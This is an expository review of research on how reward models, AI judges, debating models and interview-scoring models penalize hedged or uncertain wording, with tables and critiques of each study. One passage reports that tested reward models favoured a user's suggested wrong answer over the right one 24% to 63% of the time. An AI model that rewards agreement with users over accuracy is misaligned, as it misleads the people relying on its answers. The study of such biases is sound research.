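Reward models are usually trained so that the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer. If these scores followed that rule, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters prefer the plain opening 99.7% of the time. But the openings were scored with no answer after them, so the scores may not apply to complete answers.

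The preference data behind this reward model show a much weaker dislike of hedges. Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Raters therefore chose about 47% of the texts with a hedge, which lowers the log-odds of being chosen by only about 0.12. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). When the researchers compared pairs, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. So the raters mildly disliked hedges but didn't particularly like confidence.

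The raters may have had good reason to penalize hedges. The same researchers asked nine models from that period multiple-choice questions with four options. The models were right 53% of the time when they used boosters and 32% when they used hedges. That gap justifies a discount of about 0.87 in log-odds for hedged answers relative to boosted ones. The raters saw different texts, including summaries, so their penalty isn't directly comparable to this discount. Still, the data don't show that the raters penalized hedges more than accuracy warranted.

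Training can turn raters' mild bias against hedging into a large change in a model's style. By the formula for preference training in the first section, a score difference of 0.12 with a penalty weight of, say, 0.1 lowers the log-odds of hedging by 0.12/0.1, or 1.2. A model that used to hedge half its answers would then hedge about 23% of them.

These results cover models and ratings from 2023 or earlier. Newer reward models are built on better base models and trained on more carefully selected data, which might have removed the problem.

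### Reward models in 2026

The problem has persisted. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on complete answers to questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Four were at or near the top of a leading benchmark for reward models, and the fifth was the OpenAssistant model from the earlier study. Each answer was either stated plainly or began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

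A sound reward model that can do the task, they argue, should rank four kinds of answer in this order:

right and plain ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

A hedge makes a right answer a little less useful and a wrong answer less misleading, so a reward model should score a right answer higher without a hedge and a wrong answer higher with one. The table shows how often each reward model followed two parts of this order, averaged over the four sets of questions, and how many percentage points its accuracy fell when the right answer was hedged.

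| Reward model | Preferred hedged wrong answer to plain wrong one | Preferred hedged right answer to plain wrong one | Accuracy lost through the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

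Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was stated plainly, three of the five models picked the wrong one more than half the time. The older model lost the least, but it had little accuracy to lose, since it picked right answers at about the rate of chance even without hedges.

The preference for plain wrong answers had one clear exception. On PlausibleQA, a set of questions with tempting wrong options, the AllenAI model scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time. Modern reward models therefore do not inevitably penalize hedges heavily, though this one did on mathematics.

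Someone could object that the ideal order depends on the reward model being able to identify the right answers. If it can't, and hedged answers in its training data were usually worse, then a hedge is evidence of a mistake, and it would be reasonable for the model to give a hedged answer of unknown quality a lower score.

This objection could justify some discount, but it doesn't fit the results well. Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether a reward model had ranked the plain right answer first. A hedge should do less harm to a right answer that the model already scores too low. But on questions where the model hadn't ranked the right answer first, the three Skywork models still scored its plain version above the hedged one 79% to 100% of the time, compared with 91% to 100% on the others. Their preference for plain versions depended little on whether they had ranked the right answer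 first.

A further test added a label of low, medium or high confidence to right answers. A good reward model would favor "high" mainly on questions it could answer correctly. The correlation between the label it favored and its own correctness ranged from about 0 to 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. So even the best of the five did this only loosely. (The researchers could remove most of the penalty for hedges by editing the reward models' internal activity.)

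The preference for unhedged wrong answers is the most worrying result for developers who use these reward models, because a model being trained that doesn't know an answer will usually score higher by guessing plainly than by hedging the same guess.

### From hedged answers to hedged sources

Such a reward model may produce a language model that distrusts hedged sources, but this is an inference, because the reward model scores the language model's own writing. A model can learn to avoid "I think" in its answers and still correctly interpret the phrase when a witness uses it. Fein and colleagues didn't examine which biases the trained models pick up.

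There are still reasons to suspect some transfer. A language model uses the same network to read and to write, so training that makes hedged wording less likely in its answers could also change how it processes hedges in a document. A model used as an AI judge does a task very similar to the reward model's, so a bias against hedged answers could transfer to that task more easily than to judging whether a witness is right.

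Training after pretraining can change which sources a model believes, though the closest direct evidence concerns users versus documents rather than hedging or self-deprecation. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) compares pretrained models with versions that have had further training, which usually includes preference training. In the Llama family, the average ratio of reliance on users' assertions to reliance on documents' assertions fell from 1.19 to 0.85, so the models went from favoring users to favoring documents. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 0.95 to 0.84.

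But a simple theory of transfer doesn't easily explain the direction of this change. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also favored agreement with users. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise get right, it favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. If a bias in reward models carried over directly into trust in sources, further training should have made models rely more on users, but it made them rely on users less. The studies used different models, and the further training included more than preference ratings, so this doesn't rule out transfer. Still, we can't infer how much a model trusts a source from the answers its reward model prefers.

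Preference training could also make a model neglect hedged sources without making it rate them as less reliable. Suppose one document states a date plainly and another gives a different date with "probably". If plain answers earn higher scores, the model can score well by repeating the plain document's date, or by repeating the hedged document's date without the "probably". The second answer would give the hedged source too much weight. Since both answers score well, the reward model's penalty for hedging doesn't determine whether the language model will give hedged sources too little weight or too much.

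## Hedged answers before AI judges and AI debaters

If reward models' bias against hedges carries over to language models, it may show up in AI judges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with a benchmark called EMBER. One part has 2,000 answers to quiz questions, which the judge marks as correct or incorrect by comparing each with a reference answer. The other has 823 pairs of answers to short instructions, and the judge picks the correct answer in each pair.

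The researchers had GPT-4o add a hedge or a booster to each answer without changing its claims. They took these phrases from lists of the 20 hedges and 20 boosters that language models used most, then checked the wording by hand. Five models acted as judges, and GPT-4o was the strongest of them.

### Grading against a reference

One question in this test is who proposed the first accurate model of DNA, and the reference answer is Watson and Crick. An answer that names them is right whether or not it begins with "I'm not sure, but". The judge can see the reference answer, so it doesn't need to guess from the tone how much the writer knew, and it should discount hedged answers little, if at all.

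Suppose a judge correctly accepts the plain answer about DNA but rejects the hedged one, and wrongly rejects a plain answer to another question but accepts the hedged version. The two changes cancel, so its accuracy is the same with hedges as without. EMBER therefore also reports the *verdict switch rate*, the share of verdicts that differ between the plain and the marked version, which counts both changes. The change in accuracy shows whether hedges made the judge more or less accurate overall.

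The table shows how often each judge was correct about answers that GPT-4 had written, 844 of them right and 156 wrong.

| Judge | Right answers, plain | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 88.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
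| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the right answers once they had a hedge. Almost all of its switches went the same way: 47.3% of its verdicts on right answers changed from "correct" to "incorrect", and 0.1% changed back. Its larger sibling, Llama-3-70B, lost only 3.0 points. (Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favored marked answers. Their separate results for the two sets of questions show that it too marked down hedged right answers, so the main table seems to have its columns for right and wrong answers swapped.)

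The judges were more accurate on wrong answers when those answers were hedged, because of the same bias. A judge that rejects hedged answers more readily, whether they are right or wrong, will catch more of the wrong ones. Llama-3-8B accepted 53% of the plain wrong answers and 13% of the hedged ones. A hedge lowered its log-odds of accepting an answer by about 2.0 when the answer was wrong and by about 3.0 when it was right, so hedges made it stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a test with as many wrong answers as right ones, the loss on right answers and the gain on wrong ones would nearly have cancelled, lowering average accuracy by 3.4 points.

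More capable judges weren't reliably less affected by hedging. GPT-4o lost 19.0 points on correct but hedged answers, far more than the older GPT-3.5-turbo. The loss also depended on the answers' source. When they came from an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, GPT-4o lost 6.6 points and Llama-3-8B lost 25.8. Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Some of the judges' losses may be justified, because an answer that calls its own claim unlikely has arguably not given the right answer. But "seems unlikely" and "I don't know" make up only about 11% of the hedges. A judge that rejected every answer with one of those two phrases, and ignored all other hedges, would lose only about 11 points, far less than GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B lost.

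### Choosing between two answers

In the second part of EMBER, the judge has no reference answer and must rely on its own knowledge. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for the first answer. The table shows how often the judges picked the right answer.

| Judge | Both plain | Right hedged, wrong plain | Right hedged, wrong boosted | Right plain, wrong hedged |
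|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 52.2% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 63.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 88.8% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.3% | 96.2% |

Llama-3-70B seemed the safest of the larger judges because it hardly reacted to hedges when it had a reference, but it lost 16.5 points when a hedged right answer faced a plain wrong one. GPT-4o, which had seemed the riskiest, lost only 5.0. A single score for how much a model penalizes hedges would therefore be misleading, because the size of the penalty depends on the task.

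A hedged right answer did slightly better against a boosted wrong answer than against a plain wrong answer. The judges thus favored plain answers most, then boosted ones, then hedged ones, which matches the order of the OpenAssistant reward model's scores. A judge relying on the confidence heuristic would have ranked boosted answers first. These judges seem to have penalized any comment on certainty, especially expressions of doubt.

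As with reward models, some discount could be fair when the judge doesn't know the answer. But hedges also changed verdicts when both answers were hedged, which gave the judge no reason to prefer either. Llama-3-8B was about as accurate when both answers were hedged (78.9%) as when both were plain (77.0%), yet it switched its verdict on 22.1% of the pairs.

Lee and colleagues tested how hedging could affect a real comparison between models. They asked Llama-3-70B to compare answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, in pairs where both, one or neither could be right. The stronger model won 58.6% of the comparisons when all the answers were plain, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers. A developer who relied on the second result would have concluded that the weaker model was much better.

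Warning Llama-3-70B that such markers may be deceptive, or having it write out its reasoning before the verdict, had mixed results. When it judged pairs of answers, the loss on hedged right answers fell from 16.5 points to 14.2 with the warning and to 7.7 with reasoning. When it graded answers against a reference, the loss grew from 3.0 points to 4.3 with the warning and to 13.6 with reasoning. Reasoning may have let the judge argue that an unsure answer hadn't really answered the question, though the researchers don't examine this.

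### Why human graders were not swayed

Lee and colleagues also gave 100 of the quiz answers, with their references, to nine people. Three graded the plain versions, three the boosted ones and three the hedged ones. The graders were 87.3% accurate on both the plain and boosted versions and 87.0% accurate on the hedged ones.

This comparison is small, and its averages combine right and wrong answers, so they could miss a modest rise in strictness. They would still show a shift as large as Llama-3-8B's. That model's accuracy in judging GPT-4's answers, right and wrong together, fell from about 87.5% to 54% when the answers were hedged.

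The graders and raters had different tasks, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the preference data, in which raters mildly disfavored hedged texts. The graders decided whether an answer matched a reference, and adding "I'm not sure, but" doesn't change whether it does. The raters chose the text they preferred, usually without a reference. They could have accepted a hedged answer as correct and still preferred a plain one for its style, or they could have used the hedge as a clue to accuracy, which the graders didn't need.

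The AI judges did the same task as the graders, with the same reference, but several of them behaved more like the raters. Training on human preferences could have caused this, but it can't easily explain why Llama-3-8B lost 47 points and Llama-3-70B lost three, since they are two sizes of the same model family. The smaller model may have been worse at keeping to the question it was asked.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

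EMBER's five judges are now old, and newer ones do better. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges on 351 pairs of answers that people had already compared. A language model rewrote the better answer to weaken or remove its expressions of confidence and rewrote the worse one to sound assertive. The researchers then measured how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

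Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 5.9% of its correct verdicts, Kimi K2 9.0%, o4-mini 10.3% and DeepSeek-R1 11.6%. GPT-3.5-turbo, which was also tested in EMBER, lost 35.3%. Prometheus-7B, a small model specially trained to judge, lost the most at 68.4%, compared with 23.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size. Zhou, Huang and colleagues suggest that training a model to judge may teach it to rely on superficial features of the answers.

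These figures could be too high or too low as a measure of the penalty for hedging:

- Removing confidence from an answer can leave it plain. The researchers' own example sets a plain right answer against a wrong one that begins with "Undoubtedly". EMBER's judges tended to prefer plain answers to boosted ones, so a pair like that hardly tests a dislike of hedges.
- The researchers started with 500 pairs and kept only those in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong judge, still favored the better answer after the rewriting. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had damaged the better answer, but it may also have removed those in which a change of tone fooled Gemini.
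- Some of the changed verdicts may be ordinary inconsistency. Over all twelve kinds of bias that the study tested, 384 of Claude's verdicts went from right to wrong and 291 went from wrong to right.

The wording may also explain why two recent Skywork reward models lost only 6 to 7% of their correct verdicts here. Fein and colleagues, who used an explicit hedge, found much larger losses in similar Skywork models.

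A more recent paper, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), includes stronger judges and uses 500 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether hair keeps growing after death. A language model rewrote the right answers to sound uncertain and the wrong ones to sound indisputable. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%.

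Yin and colleagues didn't test the same answers without the rewriting, so we can't tell how many of the errors came from tone. Even if tone caused every error, the rewriting lowered Claude's accuracy on these questions by at most 1.0 point, and the other two models' by at most 7.6.

That is much better than Llama-3-8B's result, but the test was easy. It used questions about famous misconceptions, which a capable judge can already answer correctly with little need to use tone as a clue. The rewriting was also unreliable, and even the paper's own example of a hedged answer contains no hedge.

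An explicit warning not to penalize phrases such as "I think" raised the two weaker judges to about 96% and left Claude at 99.0%. These results are hard to interpret because the hedged answer in every pair was the right one. A judge that overreacted to the warning by favoring hedged answers would have scored even better. A fair test of the warning would also need hedged wrong answers.

Invented references fooled the same judges much more often than a confident tone did. When the wrong answers cited fake studies, Claude's accuracy was 78.8% and Gemma's was 51.0%, about chance. The rewriting also made some of the right answers in this test casual or hesitant. One says that vaccines and autism aren't linked but adds "not totally sure though". Tone alone had little effect on these judges, so the fake citations probably caused most of the drop in accuracy. An honest source that hedges may now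 be more likely to lose to a rival that appears to have evidence than to one that only sounds certain.

### When models hear each other's confidence

In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Developers hope the models will correct each other's mistakes this way. The debaters often state their confidence as a number, so these experiments show how models respond to another model's doubt in general, but give only indirect evidence of how they respond to a word like "perhaps".

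In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) had two open models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, debate 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model answered and gave its confidence. The other looked for flaws in the answer, and if it disagreed, each model had another chance to change its answer. Debate raised Qwen3's accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek's from 78.0% to 87.5%.

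Both models were more likely to give up their answer when the opponent was more confident. But Vamosi and Forkert say it is unclear whether the models were responding to the confidence score or to more compelling critiques. Question difficulty could matter too. The debaters were less confident on the harder types of question, so a confident opponent may have appeared more often on questions where its objection was easy to verify. Separating these explanations would require showing a model the same critique with different confidence scores.

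The confidence scores were unreliable. Neither model ever reported confidence below 60%, and both were about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. The researchers had told the first speaker to be self-confident, which probably contributed. A confident debater could still lose the argument, though. In 577 cases, the debate corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence.

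Stated confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in other debates. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), which covers 24,500 opening answers to exam questions, debaters' stated confidence averaged 99.5 out of 100 when they were right and 97.2 when they were wrong. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with first-round confidence but only 0.10 with accuracy. Answers with a confidence of 90% or more were right about 58% of the time, while those between 60% and 70% were right 63% of the time.

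Calibration can make confidence scores useful. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, attached a score from 0 to 100 to every answer in debates between GPT-4o-mini and either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. They took the score from the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, or asked the model for a number. To calibrate the scores, they measured how often answers with a given raw score were right on a separate set of questions, then fitted a curve that converts raw scores into realistic ones.

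With Llama as the partner and calibrated scores of the first kind, accuracy on a broad exam rose from 78.3% to 83.3%. Part of such a gain could come from how the system settled disagreements. Without scores it chose between the two final answers at random, and with scores it took the more confident one. But the debaters improved individually as well. Llama's own final answers on the exam went from 76.7% right to 83.4%, so it was making better use of what it read. (The instructions told the debaters to pay special attention to the scores, so this doesn't show what models do unprompted.)

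The debates with Phi-4 show how raw scores can mislead. Lin and Hooi looked at cases in which one debater was right, the other was wrong and their scores differed. With raw scores, the right debater had the higher score in 61% of these cases at the start, but in only 27% after a round of debate. Perhaps the disagreements that remained after that round were mostly those in which the wrong debater didn't change its answer. With calibrated scores, the figures were 67% and 57%. The pair's final accuracy was 83.5% with calibrated scores, 80.1% with raw scores and 80.5% with no scores.

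If the surer debater is right 67% of the time and nothing else separates the two, a judge should lean towards that debater by about 0.7 in log-odds. If the surer debater is right only 27% of the time, the judge should lean towards the other by about 1.0, so a habit of discounting the less sure debater would be badly mistaken.

### Training debaters to use confidence

A model could learn both to give honest confidence scores and to weigh other models' scores correctly. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a mathematical account of why debate often fails to help when agents don't share their confidence. Suppose an agent's belief is a set of counts, 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so that it is 60% sure of the right answer. It reads answers from five copies of itself, of which three on average are right, and adds one count for each. On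 average it now has counts of 6 and 4, so it is still 60% sure.

The agent could also weigh each answer by its confidence. If right answers have full confidence and wrong ones have half, the same five answers add 3 to the count for the right answer and 1 to the count for the wrong one. The agent's belief in the right answer rises to 6/9, or 67%. If right answers have half confidence and wrong ones have full, they add 1.5 and 2, and its belief falls to 53%. Weighing by confidence helps only if the more confident answers are right more often, which the researchers' proof assumes.

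To make that assumption hold, Zhu and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to attach honest confidence scores to their answers. If w is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, part of the reward was proportional to log(w) when the answer was right and to log(1 − w) when it was wrong. A model earns the most on average by stating its real chance of being right. If it is right 70% of the time, it averages −0.61 for saying 70% and −0.93 for saying 95%, because confident mistakes are penalized so heavily. The rest of the reward was for answering correctly after reading the other agents' answers and scores, which taught the models to use those scores.

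The researchers then ran debates among five copies of a trained model. On a set of graduate-level science questions not used in training, Llama's accuracy was 35.2%, compared with 31.6% for ordinary debate and 29.0% for a majority vote without debate. On a set of school science questions, also not used in training, it was 88.2%, compared with 80.2% for ordinary debate and 83.2% for the vote. The gains over a majority vote were smaller on the sets used in training, and on one of them Llama did very slightly worse than the vote.

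Some of this improvement could come from the extra practice at combining answers. The researchers also trained versions of the models to pick the best answer without confidence scores. When both versions started from the same kind of deliberately varied opening answers, the one with scores did better in 11 of 12 comparisons across the six full question sets. Its average advantage over all 12 was about 1.4 points, so confidence scores seem to help a little.

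These agents learned to interpret scores from copies of themselves, which had the same training and used the same scale, so the skill may not carry over to hedges such as "I think" from an unfamiliar source.

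## Job interviews scored by AI

A model that scores job interviews has to judge an unfamiliar candidate's ability largely from what the candidate says, including everyday hedges. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hedging lowers candidates' scores. It used 100 common interview questions for software engineers, some technical and some about teamwork or career plans. Each question had a hedged answer and a confident one that were meant to have the same content. The hedges included "I think", "perhaps", "might" and "sort of".

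Each simulated interview had three steps:

1. The researchers drew ten questions at random.
2. A model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for "clarity, relevance, and depth", and gave its reasons. A 3 meant that the answer met the requirements and had some good examples, and a 1 meant that it had none.
3. The model read through the answers, ratings and reasons and decided whether the candidate should advance, advance with reservations or not advance.

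Seven models each ran 20 interviews with hedged answers and 20 with confident ones. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610.

The paper describes the hedged ratings as 25.6% lower, but the gap of 0.666 is about 20% of the confident score. The 25.6% figure roughly matches the gap divided by the hedged score, which is how much *higher* the confident ratings were. Neither percentage means much on a scale that starts at 1, so it's clearer to say that hedging lowered ratings by two-thirds of a point, where the largest possible drop is four points.

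| Model | Hedged answers | Confident answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.83 | 3.24 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 2.86 | 3.39 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.25 | 2.80 | 0.55 |
| Command R+ | 2.65 | 3.25 | 0.60 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 2.80 | 3.44 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.42 | 3.07 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.44 | 3.74 | 1.30 |

(The paper's own list gives Phi-4 a confident score of 3.89, but the overall average and a separate list of gaps both fit 3.39.)

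Every model rated hedged answers lower, and Llama-3.3-70B had twice the gap of any other. In EMBER's grading test, hedges badly affected the smaller Llama's grading but hardly changed the 70B model's. Those were earlier versions doing a different task, so a model's results on one kind of judging seem a poor guide to its results on another. Size doesn't explain the interview results either, since Command R+ is the largest of the seven models but has the median gap. All seven are old, and most were small even by 2025 standards.

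The models also rejected hedging candidates, or advanced them with reservations, more often than confident ones. These decisions aren't really independent evidence, because each model could see its own low ratings when it decided. Hedging candidates averaged below 3, the mark for meeting requirements, in all seven models, while confident candidates averaged above 3 in all but Llama-3.1-8B. Even though the gap is moderate, an employer with a cutoff at 3 would usually reject the average hedging candidate and keep the average confident one.

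### How well the answers matched

If each pair of answers had the same content, the whole gap must come from the wording. Kharchenko and colleagues had GPT-4o produce the variations from a single good answer and then compared the versions by hand. Even so, the three pairs that they print as samples don't quite match:

- Asked about their greatest strength, one candidate says "I think one of my strengths is problem-solving", which stops short of calling it the greatest. The confident candidate does call it that, and adds something about applying efficient algorithms.
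- Asked how they balance several projects, the confident candidate mentions task management tools. The hedging candidate mentions no tools but does say what decides the priorities, namely urgency and impact.
- Asked about Big-O notation, which describes how an algorithm's demands grow with the size of its input, the hedging candidate says that it "mainly" concerns the worst case. That makes the answer more accurate, because programmers use the notation for average cases too.

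These differences don't all favor the confident candidate. But the answers are only a sentence or two long and the rubric gives higher scores for examples, so one concrete detail could easily change a rating. A second confident version of each answer would have been a useful control, to show how much the ratings change when the wording differs but the confidence stays the same.

Many of the low-scoring answers the researchers highlight contain "I try to", such as "I try to take it constructively" in an answer about feedback. This hedge differs from "I think" because someone who tries to meet deadlines has claimed less than someone who meets them, and an interviewer could fairly give the first person slightly less credit. One supposed example of the bias, a definition of microservices that Phi-4 rated 2, has no hedge in the part the researchers quote.

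A side experiment avoids most of this problem. The researchers removed words such as "the" and "a" from answers, as speakers of languages without articles often do. Four of the seven models rated these answers significantly differently from the originals, with the clearest result in Llama-3.3-70B. Removing articles changes almost none of the content, so at least some of the models were probably grading style as well as substance. The paper reports only significance levels for this test, so it's unclear whether the effect was as large as the one for hedging.

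### The reasons the models gave

Kharchenko and colleagues also read the reasons the models gave for their final decisions in 11 hedged and 11 confident interviews per model. They excluded DeepSeek because its output broke off too early, leaving 66 interviews of each kind. Those reasons included a lack of detail in 60 of the hedged interviews (roughly 90%) and 53 of the confident ones (roughly 80%).

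The researchers argue that these similar figures show the answers were equally detailed, which would leave style as the main explanation for the gap. That conclusion seems premature, because each decision covered ten answers and a complaint counted once however often the model made it, so nearly every interview was likely to have one. The count can't show whether the models found the hedged answers slightly thin or very thin. It suggests that they found both kinds of answer thin, which is understandable given their length.

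The remarks about competence are more telling. Llama-3.3-70B credited 7 of the 11 confident candidates with at least a basic technical understanding, but only 2 of the 11 hedging ones. It praised five confident candidates for a clear or deep understanding and no hedging ones. It complained about poor communication in just two of the hedged interviews. Going by its own account, then, this model mostly thought that hedging candidates *knew* less, which is closer to a source discount than to a complaint about how they spoke. (A model that has just read ten low ratings may simply write a verdict to fit them, so its account isn't proof of what caused the ratings.)

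One objection is that interviews also test communication. The rubric includes clarity, and verbal communication is one of the ten question categories. A candidate who can't give a direct answer may also have trouble explaining a technical decision to colleagues.

This could justify some penalty, but probably not one this large. If the questions were spread evenly over the categories, even a drop from 5 to 1 on every communication question would lower the overall average by only 0.4 points. The rest of the gap would have to come from categories such as problem solving and time management. Clarity counts in all of them, but "I think" hardly makes a one-sentence answer less clear.

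The discount is easier to justify if hedging predicts something the answer doesn't show, such as how the candidate would handle a follow-up question. Setting a fair discount would then require knowing how well people who hedge in interviews later do the job. The candidates in this experiment were invented, so they have no job performance to compare with the ratings. These models discounted hedged answers, and the reasons they gave don't obviously justify it, but we can't tell how much of the discount was a mistake.

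### What human interviewers do

Kharchenko and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the same answers, but older research provides a partial baseline and suggests that human interviewers penalize hedging too. In *Employment Interview Outcomes and Speech Style Effects*, Parton, Siltanen and colleagues (2002) played recorded interviews to two groups. According to McFarland's *Effects of Job Stereotype, Applicant Gender, and Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles* (2007), the groups were 185 students and 153 people who routinely interviewed applicants at banks, hospitals, schools and other workplaces. They heard a three-and-a-half-minute interview for an entry-level banking job, either plain or with 15 hedges and 15 hesitations added to the candidate's answers.

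Listeners rated the plain speaker as more competent and more employable. The professionals thought the hesitant version showed less competence, while the students didn't distinguish between the two. Interviewing experience therefore didn't remove the penalty and may have taught people to apply it. In McFarland's own experiment, which used telephone interviews for teaching jobs, the plainer style again made a better overall impression and made candidates seem more employable.

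Parton's recordings mixed hedges with hesitations, as the courtroom studies of "powerless" speech did, so the separate effect of the hedges is unknown. The models read text with no "uh"s, so their effect sizes can't be compared with Parton's.

Human interviewers can also object to too much assertiveness. McFarland describes a 1992 study in which 56 personnel officers watched videos of aggressive, assertive and nonassertive candidates. The officers were most likely to hire the assertive candidates and rated the other two groups lower. Kharchenko and colleagues compared only hedged and confident answers, so their results don't show whether a model would also prefer assertive candidates to aggressive ones.

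If the models learned from human judgments like these, we'd expect the penalty in their ratings. But none of these studies tested whether candidates who hedged would have done worse at the job.

### Hedging in real interviews

The penalty for hedging doesn't show up in the only comparison in this section that used real candidates. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 score practice interviews by 99 job seekers in India and 95 in the UK and Ireland. The candidates answered five questions on video, with up to five minutes for each, and the models read the transcripts. The researchers tested whether the share of hedges in a transcript predicted its scores, controlling for the candidate's region, sentence length, readability, range of vocabulary and use of assertive words.

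Candidates who hedged more scored slightly higher on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling, but none of these estimates was statistically significant. The estimates aren't precise enough to rule out a small penalty for hedging. And since nobody altered the answers, a real penalty could be hidden if people who hedge also tend to give more thoughtful answers.

Still, the contrast with the invented interviews is large enough to need an explanation, and answer length seems a good candidate. A model that reads several minutes of someone describing a past project has much more to judge besides tone than a model that reads one sentence. Tone likewise had no detectable effect on trust among Park's human readers, who could see the AI's reasoning. The two studies also used different models, and real speakers probably vary much less in how often they hedge than the two sets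 of written answers do. Adding hedges to long, real answers would help separate these explanations.

### Who hedges more, and by how much

Kharchenko and colleagues worry mainly about unfair scores for women. If women hedge more than men, a model that penalizes hedges will tend to score women lower even when it has no information about a candidate's gender, and the lower scores will look like a judgment of merit. As evidence that women hedge more, they cite a 2020 study of job interviews by Olof Arnell, in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.32.

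That is a difference of 1.78 hedges per 1,000 words, or about 9%. The experiment tested a far bigger difference. Its three sample hedged answers have about 60 hedges per 1,000 words, and the confident answers are supposed to have none. If ratings fell in proportion to the number of hedges, a gap of 0.666 points for 60 hedges would mean a gap of about 0.02 points between the average woman and the average man. For Llama-3.3-70B it would be about 0.04. This is a rough guess from three short answers, and the first few hedges might lower the rating more than later ones, but the true figure would have to be many times larger to come near the headline gap.

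The type of hedge could matter more than the total number. Arnell's female candidates used 10.95 hedging verbs, such as "I think", per 1,000 words, and the men used 6.96. The men used slightly more hedging adverbs and modal verbs, such as "probably" and "might", which offset much of the difference. A model that lowered scores for "I think" but not for "probably" would therefore penalize women more than the totals suggest. The interview experiment didn't report results for each type of hedge.

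Broader evidence also points to a small difference. *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) combined 29 studies of tentative speech. Women hedged more than men (*d* = 0.15), so a randomly chosen woman would hedge more than a randomly chosen man about 54% of the time. For tentative language in general, the difference was 0.28 in research laboratories and 0.09 elsewhere, though the 0.09 could be due to chance. *Gendered verbal behaviour in gatekeeping encounters*, a Stockholm University thesis on 40 job interviews, counted hedges, boosters and three other features and found no significant gender difference in most of them.

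Leaper and Robnett interpret the difference as a sign of sensitivity to other people rather than a lack of assertiveness, partly because it was larger in conversations where hedging could show that sensitivity. If they are right, some of the hedges in an interview are tactful and are weak evidence of what the candidate knows. A model that applied the same discount to every candidate's hedges would then underrate people who hedge to be polite.

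The penalty would fall mostly on candidates who hedge a lot, whatever their gender. By the same rough arithmetic, a candidate who used 40 hedges per 1,000 words would score about 0.2 points lower than one who used 20. That is roughly ten times the estimated difference between the average woman and the average man.

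## Research papers rewritten to sound less sure

A research paper gives an AI judge thousands of words of methods, tables and results, unlike the short interview answers, so a few hedges ought to matter much less. AI judges already influence which papers get published. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection software classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as AI-generated.

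In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of tone using 504 papers submitted to that conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper twice, once to sound more confident and once to sound more cautious. The researchers told it not to change results, numbers, citations or technical terms, and not to write "self-deprecating" prose, so the experiment tests hedging but not self-deprecation.

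The researchers illustrate the method with a sentence from their own paper, in which changed verdicts "predominantly favor" the confident version. The phrase becomes "clearly favor" in the confident rewrite and "tend to favor" in the cautious one.

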